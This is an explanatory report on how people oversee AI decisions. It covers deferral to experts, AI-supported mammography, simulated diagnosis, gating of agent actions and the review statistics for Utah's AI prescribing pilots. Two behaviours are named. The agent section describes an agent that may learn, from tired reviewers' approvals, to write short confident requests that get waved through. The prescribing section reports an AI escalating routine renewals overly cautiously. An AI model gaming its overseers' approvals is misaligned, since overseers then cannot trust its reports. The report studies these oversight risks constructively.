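The override condition applies only to the cases that reach the expert. An AI that is wrong in 2% of all cases might be wrong in 12% of a well-chosen subset, where the expert would do more good than harm.

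In deferral, a model learns which cases to hand to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 presented it as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and AI. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated the prediction and the decision to hand over as one problem, which a system learns together. Unlike an ordinary confidence threshold, this approach usually includes an explicit model of how well the expert performs. In a simple version, the AI hands over a case if:

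probability that the expert is right − cost of asking > probability that the AI is right

Comparing the software's chance of being right with the dispatcher's can select different calls for review than a threshold on the software's confidence would. Suppose the software has a 60% chance of being right about a call with heavy wind noise, and the dispatcher has a 55% chance. The software is unsure, but asking her gains nothing. If a caller mentions snoring, the software might have an 85% chance and the dispatcher 95%. That call is worth handing over, unless the burden of asking her outweighs the ten-point gain.

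Suppose the AI in the earlier example, which makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, hands over 1,000 cases that include 120 of those errors. The same expert corrects 72 of them and introduces 44 new ones, so the total falls from 200 to 172. If she reviewed all 10,000 cases, the total would rise to 570.

The other 80 errors never reach her, because the AI was confident about them. This can happen even if its confidence scores are calibrated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines a score as calibrated if predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. Perfectly calibrated software that assigns 99% confidence to 9,000 cases will be wrong in about 90 of them. Calibration can also hold on average but fail for particular groups, for example if the software often mistranscribes one accent and assigns just as much confidence to the wrong words.

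A learned rule can do somewhat better than a threshold here. If past cases show that the software is often confidently wrong about callers who mention snoring, the rule can send those calls to a dispatcher even when the software is confident. It can't catch a kind of error that nobody has recorded, and deferral makes such errors harder to record. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system has to learn from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some of the cases. The service therefore needs to give dispatchers a random sample of the calls that were not deferred as well.

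The rule also depends on estimates of the expert's accuracy, which can go out of date. New staff may be less accurate than the people they replaced, and anyone may do worse at the end of a night shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses such changes, but other research leaves them out. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, compares rules under fixed conditions and notes that changes in experts' behaviour or availability would need a different model. Availability matters a lot in a call centre. A call worth handing to the expert on a quiet night may be better left with the AI during a storm, when the caller would join a queue of forty.

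### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

Software can also determine how many experts look at a case, rather than whether any expert does. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a randomised trial of this approach, the same Swedish trial that Sánchez reviewed.

Under the usual procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings on the image.

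The researchers counted interval cancers to find out how many cancers each method missed. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and that were diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
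| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = .031), but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. On this measure, the trial shows that it was not much worse than two radiologists, but not whether it was better.

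Most of the extra cancers behind the AI group's higher sensitivity would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in that group, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Finding the extra cancers early may still have saved lives, or some may have been growing too slowly to do harm. Sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. That makes the possibility of harmless, slow-growing cancers less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

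The 44% cut in reading workload comes from earlier results of the trial, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If two radiologists usually read each scan, 100 women require 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, so about 88 of the 100 scans would have gone to a single radiologist.

A radiologist still read each of those 88 scans and had a chance to notice a tumour if the software confidently gave the scan a low score. The expert in the deferral example never had that chance. The trial is therefore good evidence for moving the second expert to riskier cases, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans. It also introduced marks on the images and single reading at the same time, so the marks may have produced the whole benefit, while single reading may have missed a few cancers that a second radiologist would have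 found.

A call centre could copy the design by keeping a dispatcher on every call and using a risk score to decide when a nurse or supervisor should join. Hamilton County's keyword alerts already do something similar. But the nurse or supervisor would have to be free within seconds to be useful, whereas a radiologist can read a scan the next day.

### When the AI is more accurate than the expert

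On some tasks, AI now does so much better than individual experts that giving the experts the last word could be harmful. Microsoft published a large comparison in *Science* in October 2026, alongside the announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five physicians. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful tests, and one checks the work for consistency.

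The cases were simulations that Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. When the file doesn't contain a result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

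A third model grades the diagnosis out of five, and a score of four or more counts as correct on the grounds that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Nori and colleagues had physicians check both the gatekeeper and the grader. They found possible problems in eight of 508 gatekeeper replies, but none of the eight gave away the diagnosis. The physicians disagreed with the AI grader on five of 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the grader had been too strict.

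In the published study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The journal cases exaggerate the gap in ordinary care because these physicians worked alone, whereas a general physician would usually refer such a patient to specialists. The emergency cases are more relevant, though they involved no real patients whom a physician could see or examine. EconoTimes points out that the simulations also don't show whether the system would improve anybody's health.

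Suppose all the same that the 80% and 47% carried over to a hospital. If the physician's diagnosis always prevailed, the AI's advantage would disappear and accuracy would be 47%. A rough calculation shows what a better arrangement could achieve. If the two made their errors independently, 100 patients would divide like this:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 38 | 42 |
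| AI wrong | 9 | 11 |

The AI is right about 42 patients whom the physician gets wrong, and the physician is right about nine whom the AI gets wrong. So when only one of them is right, it is the AI more than four times out of five. A hospital would like to correct the AI's errors on those nine without overriding its correct answers on the 42. In practice, there would probably be fewer than nine, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

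When the physician and the AI disagree, neither has to prevail automatically. If the patient can wait, the hospital can order another test or ask a specialist. The physician has a stronger claim to prevail when she has information the AI lacks. If she notices that the patient's speech has become slurred since the AI recorded his history, she should act on that immediately. But if she has read the same history and merely favours another diagnosis, the AI is more likely to be right.

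A more accurate diagnosis doesn't settle who should decide what happens next. epocrates describes another *Science* study from 2026, in which blinded physicians reviewed diagnoses for 76 real emergency department cases. At initial triage, an OpenAI model had given a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for attending physicians. The gap was widest at this stage, which challenges the idea that experts are most needed when information is scarce, although the model worked only from text. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Peter Brodeur, one of the study's lead authors, warned that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest tests "that could expose a patient to harm". A physician could accept the model's diagnoses but refuse a risky scan.

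Microsoft next plans to work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test how well MAI-DxO triages patients in emergency department waiting rooms, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. If the researchers also find out what was wrong with each patient, their counts could replace the invented ones in the table above.

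### When the AI acts faster than people can read

An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal, may act too fast for anyone to check it, even if it is often wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users who must approve step after step develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve.

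Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Their evidence comes largely from office work and programming, and the colonoscopy studies do not prove that experts lose skill in this way. But the problem of speed would remain even if reviewers kept their skills.

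An agent that manages a city's ambulances might make 600 decisions an hour, most of which move an idle vehicle to a better waiting place. A dispatcher who approved every decision would have six seconds for each and could do nothing else. If only 30 of the 600 diverted an ambulance already on its way to a patient, she could approve just those, spend a minute on each, and still have half of every hour for other work.

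Mitchell and colleagues call the two parts of this arrangement bounded autonomy, which specifies what an agent may do without approval, and action gating, which requires explicit verification before the agent takes a consequential step. Gating has an important advantage over deferral because it depends on what an action could do, regardless of how confident the AI is. Even if the agent is wrongly certain that an ambulance should turn round, the dispatcher still sees the request.

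Requiring an expert's approval before an AI agent acts works well only if waiting is reasonably safe. While a dispatcher considers a diversion, the ambulance keeps heading to its original patient, though the patient it might be diverted to has to wait. Delaying the first ambulance to a new emergency is much harder to justify, so it would be better to let the agent send it and let the dispatcher recall it.

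The dispatcher may also lack the context to judge a request, because she hasn't followed the hundreds of moves that led to it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. For ambulances, this could be a map showing where the vehicles are and where the agent proposes to send them. The map would also help with harm that builds up over many moves. Moving one idle ambulance is harmless, but twenty such moves could leave a suburb with none. Checking each move separately wouldn't prevent that, so the agent also needs a limit on the overall result, such as a minimum number of vehicles in each district.

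Developers can create a further problem by treating approvals as proof of good work. If a tired dispatcher approves short, confident requests, an agent trained on her approvals may learn to write more of them. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from related research and have not observed it. They suggest checking the agent's account of its actions against the raw log, which seems worth doing in any case.

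Mitchell and colleagues argue for their position without testing these measures together in a working service. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. Practice might make a dispatcher faster at reading requests, but probably not a hundred times faster.

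### Rules written in advance or judgement in each case

Limits and gates let experts do some of their work before an emergency. For example, a medical director can decide in advance which callers an AI may send to a nurse line.

Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* for relying mainly on decisions made before a system goes live. He considers late human intervention too slow and inconsistent for a crisis, and too subject to the biases and information gaps that the AI was meant to address. In one of his examples, a police dispatch system sends officers disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. Overriding individual recommendations would not change the training data or the definition of risk, and a change in one area could have unintended effects in others. He wants people to settle these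 trade-offs openly before deployment.

This is persuasive for errors that show up only across many calls, such as the accent bias Seattle was warned about. It is also persuasive for choices about values, such as Copenhagen's trade-off between unnecessary journeys and missed cardiac arrests.

Santoro's other example is less convincing. A system looks for threats among moving vehicles. A white van alone means nothing, but people on the ground also notice how, where and when it is being driven. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide people, designers can and should build them into the model. Often they can, as Nashville's reviewers did with their manuals. But experts can only write down the cues they know they use. In Stephen Wood's story of the two crashes, the person who wondered why someone would call 20 minutes later probably wasn't following a rule.

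Santoro disagrees with Mitchell and colleagues largely about foresight. When a system fails, Santoro wants to ask why its designers didn't anticipate the failure. Mitchell and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Each view fits a different kind of system. Software that only suggests a nurse line can act in only one way and fail in fairly few, while an agent that manages a fleet of ambulances can act and fail in far more ways.

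Rules also make errors, and a service can judge them by the same arithmetic as people. Suppose the AI suggests the nurse line for 1,000 callers over 75, and 40 of them need an ambulance. A rule that sends an ambulance to everyone over 75 would reach all 40 but make 960 unnecessary journeys. The dispatcher from the earlier examples would catch 24 of the 40 and send 48 unnecessary ambulances. The rule therefore helps 16 more people, with 57 additional unnecessary journeys for each. A city with spare ambulances might accept that, while another might prefer a narrower rule that covers only callers over 75 who have fallen.

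A service can test such a rule on last year's calls before using it, and adjust it if it sends too many ambulances. The rule will then work the same way at any hour. Stop rules have a similar advantage. A supervisor with a long queue of callers will be reluctant to switch off an AI that is answering some of them, but she doesn't have to make that decision alone if managers have already agreed to suspend the AI after two dangerous transfers in a week.

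Case-by-case authority is still valuable in cases the rules don't cover. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the view that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. The override condition gives that view some support, since an expert who reviews every output of a very accurate system can easily make the results worse. But the condition is an argument against reviewing everything, and against overriding the AI on the same evidence it had. It is a much weaker argument against a dispatcher who steps in rarely, usually because she has heard something the software missed, and whose mistakes lead to an unnecessary ambulance journey.

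For the nurse line, the two approaches could be combined fairly simply. The medical director would decide which complaints the AI may suggest transferring. A dispatcher could send an ambulance at any time without giving a reason, but would need a colleague's agreement to transfer a caller whom the rules exclude. Experienced staff would review the overrides and find out what happened to the callers. If dispatchers kept refusing to transfer people who had just left hospital, and were usually right, the director could make that a rule so that callers' safety no longer depended on which dispatcher answered.

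## How many cases must experts check before review can be reduced?

Expert review of every case is slow and expensive, so a service will usually want to reduce it once an AI system has built up a good record. Two Utah pilots in which AI systems prescribe medicines are designed to reduce review in three steps. Physicians at first approve every prescription, then check prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and finally read only a sample. How safe this is depends largely on how many cases the physicians check at each step and how many errors they miss.

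### Doctronic's three phases

Doctronic, an American health company, launched its pilot in January 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions for 191 common medicines, including antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

Under the signed agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the request to a physician.

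| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take, and requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000. Two news reports contradict these terms. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in phase two.

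The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so checking 250 decisions in each would have required at least 2,250 reviews. If 250 patients in total each renew one medicine, the average is fewer than two patients per medicine, and some medicines will probably have none.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every refill, but the company expected to automate refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

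The phase doesn't end automatically at the 250th patient. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set the results needed to pass.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

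| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The AI seems able to tell routine requests from difficult ones. Physicians questioned only 9% of the renewals it recommended, but thought that 69% of the requests it escalated needed a physician. If it had recommended renewal for every request, they would probably have agreed about 74% of the time (the 655 recommendations they didn't question plus the 87 escalated requests they thought didn't need a physician).

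The state's results also include a higher figure, 97%, which counts every recommendation that either of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information. This procedure can only raise the score, because the second physician could approve recommendations that the first had questioned but never saw the 655 that the first had approved.

Suppose second physicians had also read those 655 and objected to 5% of them, or 33. Both physicians would then have approved 622 of the 720 recommendations, or 86%. So the AI could score 86%, 91% or 97% for the same recommendations, depending on which ones get a second review. The 91% is the fairest figure because it is based on exactly one review of each recommendation.

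Even the 91% measures how often physicians agreed with the AI, which isn't the same as how often the AI was right. The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information that the AI had gathered, which could be incomplete. For example, a woman's hospital doctor might have stopped her blood pressure tablets last week because they were making her faint. Pharmacy records may still show the prescription as active, and she may not think to mention the change. The AI would recommend a renewal, a physician reading the same information would probably agree, and the case would count as a success even though the renewal would be a mistake.

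The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a full health record can show that a doctor has stopped or changed a medicine when pharmacy data do not. It recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both.

Disagreement can also be misleading. TechTarget reports that physicians who didn't approve a renewal wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Some of those requests may have been unnecessary, and the second physician thought they were in most of these cases.

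The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company has an interest in high agreement because it hopes to move on to automated refills. The physicians may still have judged every case honestly. The state has begun an independent review, which would be most informative if outside physicians judged the cases without knowing what the AI or Doctronic's physicians had decided, and if someone then checked what happened to the patients.

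Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Phase one covers 250 patients and was still under way two months after these results, so the results probably come from at most about 250 people. If the AI recommended 180 renewals (72% of 250), the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would be about 86% to 94%. With only 50 recommendations, it would be 80% to 96%.

### What a clean record can rule out

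Serious errors matter more for safety than the rate of agreement between experts and the AI, because that rate counts every disagreement equally. For example, a physician who would like a more recent cholesterol test lowers the rate as much as one who spots a dangerous drug interaction.

About three months into the pilot, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence about the AI's safety, since a physician had to authorise every renewal before the patient could get it. The ratings of disagreements are more useful because they concern harm the AI might have done without a physician. In Doctronic's analyses, which used a published scale, no disagreement was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

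Suppose, then, that physicians have reviewed n renewals and found no serious error. If the AI makes serious errors at a true rate p, the chance of such a clean run is:

chance of no serious errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If experts check 250 cases and find no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the serious error rate is about 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. At any higher rate, they would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one serious error. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

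This assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share s, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s).

| Clean cases | Reviewers catch every error | They catch 70% | They catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.33% |

The last column is close to how physicians performed when reviewing AI-drafted messages. A service would need to test its own reviewers with planted errors to find out which column applies to them.

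An AI that never made a serious error would produce the same clean run, so the limit is not a forecast. But after 250 clean cases, the error rate could still be high enough to cause 120 serious errors in the next 10,000 renewals. After 1,250 clean cases, it could be high enough to cause 24. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean cases, far more than either Utah pilot plans to review in full. For errors that rare and that serious, it makes more sense to keep the dangerous medicines off the list.

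A single serious error would raise the upper limit, though it would not prove that the AI is unsafe. One error in 250 cases gives an upper limit of about 1.9%, and two errors give about 2.5%. Officials who want to allow for an occasional error should therefore decide in advance how many they will tolerate and how many cases that requires. If they instead extend the phase after each error and stop at the next good run, almost any system will eventually pass.

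The formula also treats cases as independent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the software mishandles a patient's kidney disease, it may get all three wrong, so three renewals for one patient are weaker evidence than one renewal each for three patients. The agreement sensibly counts patients rather than renewals. If 250 error-free renewals came from only 100 patients, counting renewals would give an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate, while counting patients would give a safer limit of 3%.

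Results from a mixed group of patients can also hide a subgroup for whom the AI is unsafe. If 12 of the 250 patients take blood thinners and all 12 renewals are fine, the upper limit on the error rate for blood thinners alone is about 22%. The other 238 patients add little evidence about blood thinners, because an AI can renew allergy tablets well and still fail to ask about bleeding.

### Should the state have suspended the pilot?

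In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about side effects, interactions, the dose and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment, they wrote, may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had heard about the agreement only once the system was live.

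State officials refused the next day, saying that physicians were reviewing every decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The officials had consulted practising medical specialists before launch, received monthly reports from Doctronic, and could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to examine the data with them.

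This is a good answer for phase one, in which the AI's mistakes can reach a patient only if a physician misses them too. It doesn't answer the board's objection to phase two, when patients will get medicine on the AI's decision alone. The power to cancel a pilot that misses its benchmarks is also less reassuring when the agreement doesn't define a miss.

The board also weakens its argument by comparing the AI with a careful physician who reassesses the patient each time. State officials point out in their memo that ordinary renewals often get much less attention. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests. Officials also count the harm to patients who go without medicine because they can't get a renewal, citing an estimate of about 125,000 American deaths a year associated with not taking medicines as prescribed. Better access to renewals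 would prevent only some of those deaths.

The two sides could test their assumptions by having outside reviewers judge a mix of AI and physician renewals without knowing which were which. If physicians working through a queue made serious errors in 1% of renewals, an AI with an upper limit of 1.2% on its serious error rate would compare much better with them than if they made none.

Some independent critics want standards that apply beyond this agreement. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has called for a licensing framework for AI systems that act like clinicians, TechTarget reports. A licensing body could set the missing pass marks for everyone, which would give a company less influence over them.

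Relations between the board and the officials have since improved. The two groups have set up a joint working group, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that board members helped develop the state's next prescribing pilot.

### A shorter trial for acne creams

That pilot, run by Nolla Health, began on 5 October 2026 and lasts a year. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the pilot too has three stages of physician review. Adults with mild to moderate acne upload photos of their face and answer health questions, and the AI chooses a treatment.

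In Utah's pilot, a physician approves each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). After that, physicians review a sample each week. Accounts differ on whether the second stage ends with the 500th patient overall or covers about 500 more after the first 100. This makes little difference, since if reviewers found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.6% with 500 patients and 0.5% with 600.

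The earlier step, when the AI begins prescribing alone, matters more. Nolla's AI can do so after experts have reviewed 100 patients. Even if they find no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is still 3%. Doctronic's AI needs 250 reviewed patients, which would lower the limit to 1.2% if experts again found no errors.

Nolla's lower number is defensible because its errors should usually do less harm. The AI can offer only skin treatments from a preapproved list, and a clinician handles anything taken by mouth. Patients also check in weekly, so a cream that irritates the skin may be discovered within days, while a wrongly prescribed heart medicine could go unnoticed for much longer.

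In one respect, though, Nolla's AI has the harder task. A clinician once decided that the patient needed each medicine Doctronic renews. Nolla's AI makes that first decision itself, from photographs, and could mistake another skin condition for acne. A cream for the wrong condition may do little direct harm but delay the right treatment.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the treatment recommendations its AI made in real cases. At that rate, they would disagree with its recommendations for roughly four of the first 100 patients. The percentage doesn't show whether the AI recommended a slightly weaker cream than the physician preferred for those four patients or a treatment for something they didn't have.

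Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none had a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be 0.03%, far lower than the live stages could establish. But that limit would apply only to patients and photographs like those in the test. The first 100 live patients can reveal practical problems that a test might miss, such as people photographing themselves in a dark bathroom.

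The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also lets Nolla share de-identified patient data with state-vetted auditors for purposes that include statistical validation. Such outside review would help with the main weakness of Doctronic's first results, which is that Doctronic's own physicians produced them.

### Sampling after full review ends

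In Doctronic's third phase, physicians would read 5–10% of renewals each month. If they choose cases at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the month's errors is approximately:

chance = 1 − (1 − share sampled)^(number of errors)

| Serious errors in the month | 5% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |

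With five errors in a month, even the larger sample would have only a 41% chance of containing any of them. If the physicians also miss 30% of the errors they read, their chance of finding at least one falls to about 30%.

Random sampling is better at catching a problem that persists. If there are five errors a month, a 10% sample has a 79% chance of including at least one within three months and a 96% chance within six. But after six months, 30 patients would have received a seriously mistaken renewal.

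A percentage can also make a sample sound more thorough than it is. If experts check 10% of 300 renewals and find no errors in those 30 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is still about 10%. Checking 10% of 30,000 renewals would lower the limit to 0.1% if all 3,000 cases were free of errors. A small pilot therefore needs to review a larger share of its cases than a big one, and regulators could ensure this by requiring a minimum number of cases as well as a percentage.

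As with cases that software flags, physicians find more errors for the same effort if they concentrate on risky renewals. Suppose 100 of a month's 1,000 renewals are for higher-risk medicines. Two of those 100 contain a serious error, as do three of the other 900. The physicians have time to read 100 cases.

| How they choose 100 cases | Errors they can expect to include | Chance of including at least one |
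|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 70 higher-risk and 30 others | 1.5 | 92% |
| All 100 higher-risk | 2 | 100% |

The last row looks best, but it leaves out the other 900 cases, which contain most of the errors. The 70–30 split includes some of those cases with little downside.

A sample weighted towards risk needs an adjustment before anyone uses it to estimate the overall error rate. If physicians find two errors among the 70 higher-risk cases and none among the 30 others, the raw rate is 2%. But each higher-risk case they read stands for 1.4 in the full set, so the two errors represent about three in 1,000 renewals, or 0.3%. A newspaper that printed the 2% would make the AI look nearly seven times as dangerous as the evidence suggests. (The estimate is still shaky, because 30 clean cases are weak evidence about the other 900.)

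The state's memo applies the same idea to individual medicines. After members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns, officials proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list. For three medicines that prevent blood clots, they proposed checks that an allergy tablet would not need. Before each refill, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent neurological decline and upcoming procedures, and escalate the case if the patient reported any warning sign. These patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.

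The screening questions would apply to every patient on blood thinners before the refill. A random sample would include only a few of these patients each month, and a physician would read their cases after the pharmacy had filled the prescriptions.

### When earlier evidence stops counting

All of this arithmetic assumes that the AI makes errors at a steady rate, but a software update can change that rate. If an update replaces the underlying model after 1,250 clean cases, a strict count for the new version starts again at zero. Restarting the count is too strict if the update only corrects a spelling mistake, but it is reasonable for a new model that might ask different questions or weigh the answers differently.

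Doctronic has described a change that would weaken its early evidence. Adam Oskowitz, its other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had escalated too cautiously. In the table of 1,000 requests, that would mean renewing more of the 87 escalated requests that physicians thought routine. But the AI also escalated 193 requests that did need a physician. If the tuned version approved all 87 and a tenth of the 193, about 19 patients who needed a physician would no longer get one. The 720 recommendations that physicians reviewed before the change would contain no information about those patients.

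The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy seems to understand the risk. TechTarget reports that the office welcomed the AI's excess caution and wrote of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen". Michelle Mello of Stanford raised a broader concern about "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may change it substantially without the scrutiny the tool first received.

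A company can limit how many cases physicians must recheck by running the old and new versions of the AI on the same past cases. If the versions reach different decisions on 40 of 1,000 requests, physicians can concentrate on those 40. This works well for a change in how the AI weighs a patient's answers, but badly for a change in the questions, because nobody knows how past patients would have answered a question the old version never asked. A company would need new patients to test that change.

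Evidence from earlier cases can be weaker for new groups of patients or new medicines, even if the software stays the same. Fadul told KSL that he hopes Nolla might one day treat people from the age of 13. A clean record with 600 adults would be a reason to try this, but not to start teenagers in the third stage. Doctronic hopes to add injectable medicines that it left off its first list for safety. Each new medicine has its own side effects and interactions, and a good record with tablets wouldn't show that the AI asks about them.

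The mix of patients can also change on its own. State officials acknowledge that they don't know how Doctronic's users differ from other patients. The first few hundred people to try an AI prescriber may be younger and better at describing their medicines than later users, who may come because their local clinic has closed. Some later users may also lie to get a medicine, and even a long run of cases with honest patients is poor evidence of how the system would handle dishonest ones. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities under deliberate misuse, although officials judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

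### What should bring full review back?

Doctronic's agreement describes how review decreases but contains no rule for increasing it again after an update or an error. The state can amend the company's plan or end the pilot whenever it likes, so it isn't powerless. But as with stop rules in a call centre, it would be easier to agree on the triggers beforehand, for example:

| Trigger | Response |
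|---|---|
| A new medicine or patient group | Approval in advance for those cases, counting from zero |
| A new model, or new questions for patients | Approval in advance for all cases, up to an agreed number |
| A serious error in the monthly sample | Approval in advance for that medicine until the company finds the cause |
| A sharp rise in disagreement | Review of every case after issue until someone explains the rise |

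A single error in a 10% sample is reason enough to restore full review for that medicine. Each error found represents about ten in the full set, or about 14 if reviewers catch only 70% of the errors in the cases they read. Physicians should also check recent renewals of the same medicine, since some patients affected by undetected errors may still be taking it.

The rise in disagreement that triggers full review needs to be large enough that it would seldom happen by chance. If physicians normally question 9% of recommendations, they will question about nine in a monthly sample of 100. They would question 16 or more by chance in only about one month in 50. A service that reacted to 11 or 12 would restore full review so often that managers would soon ignore the rule.

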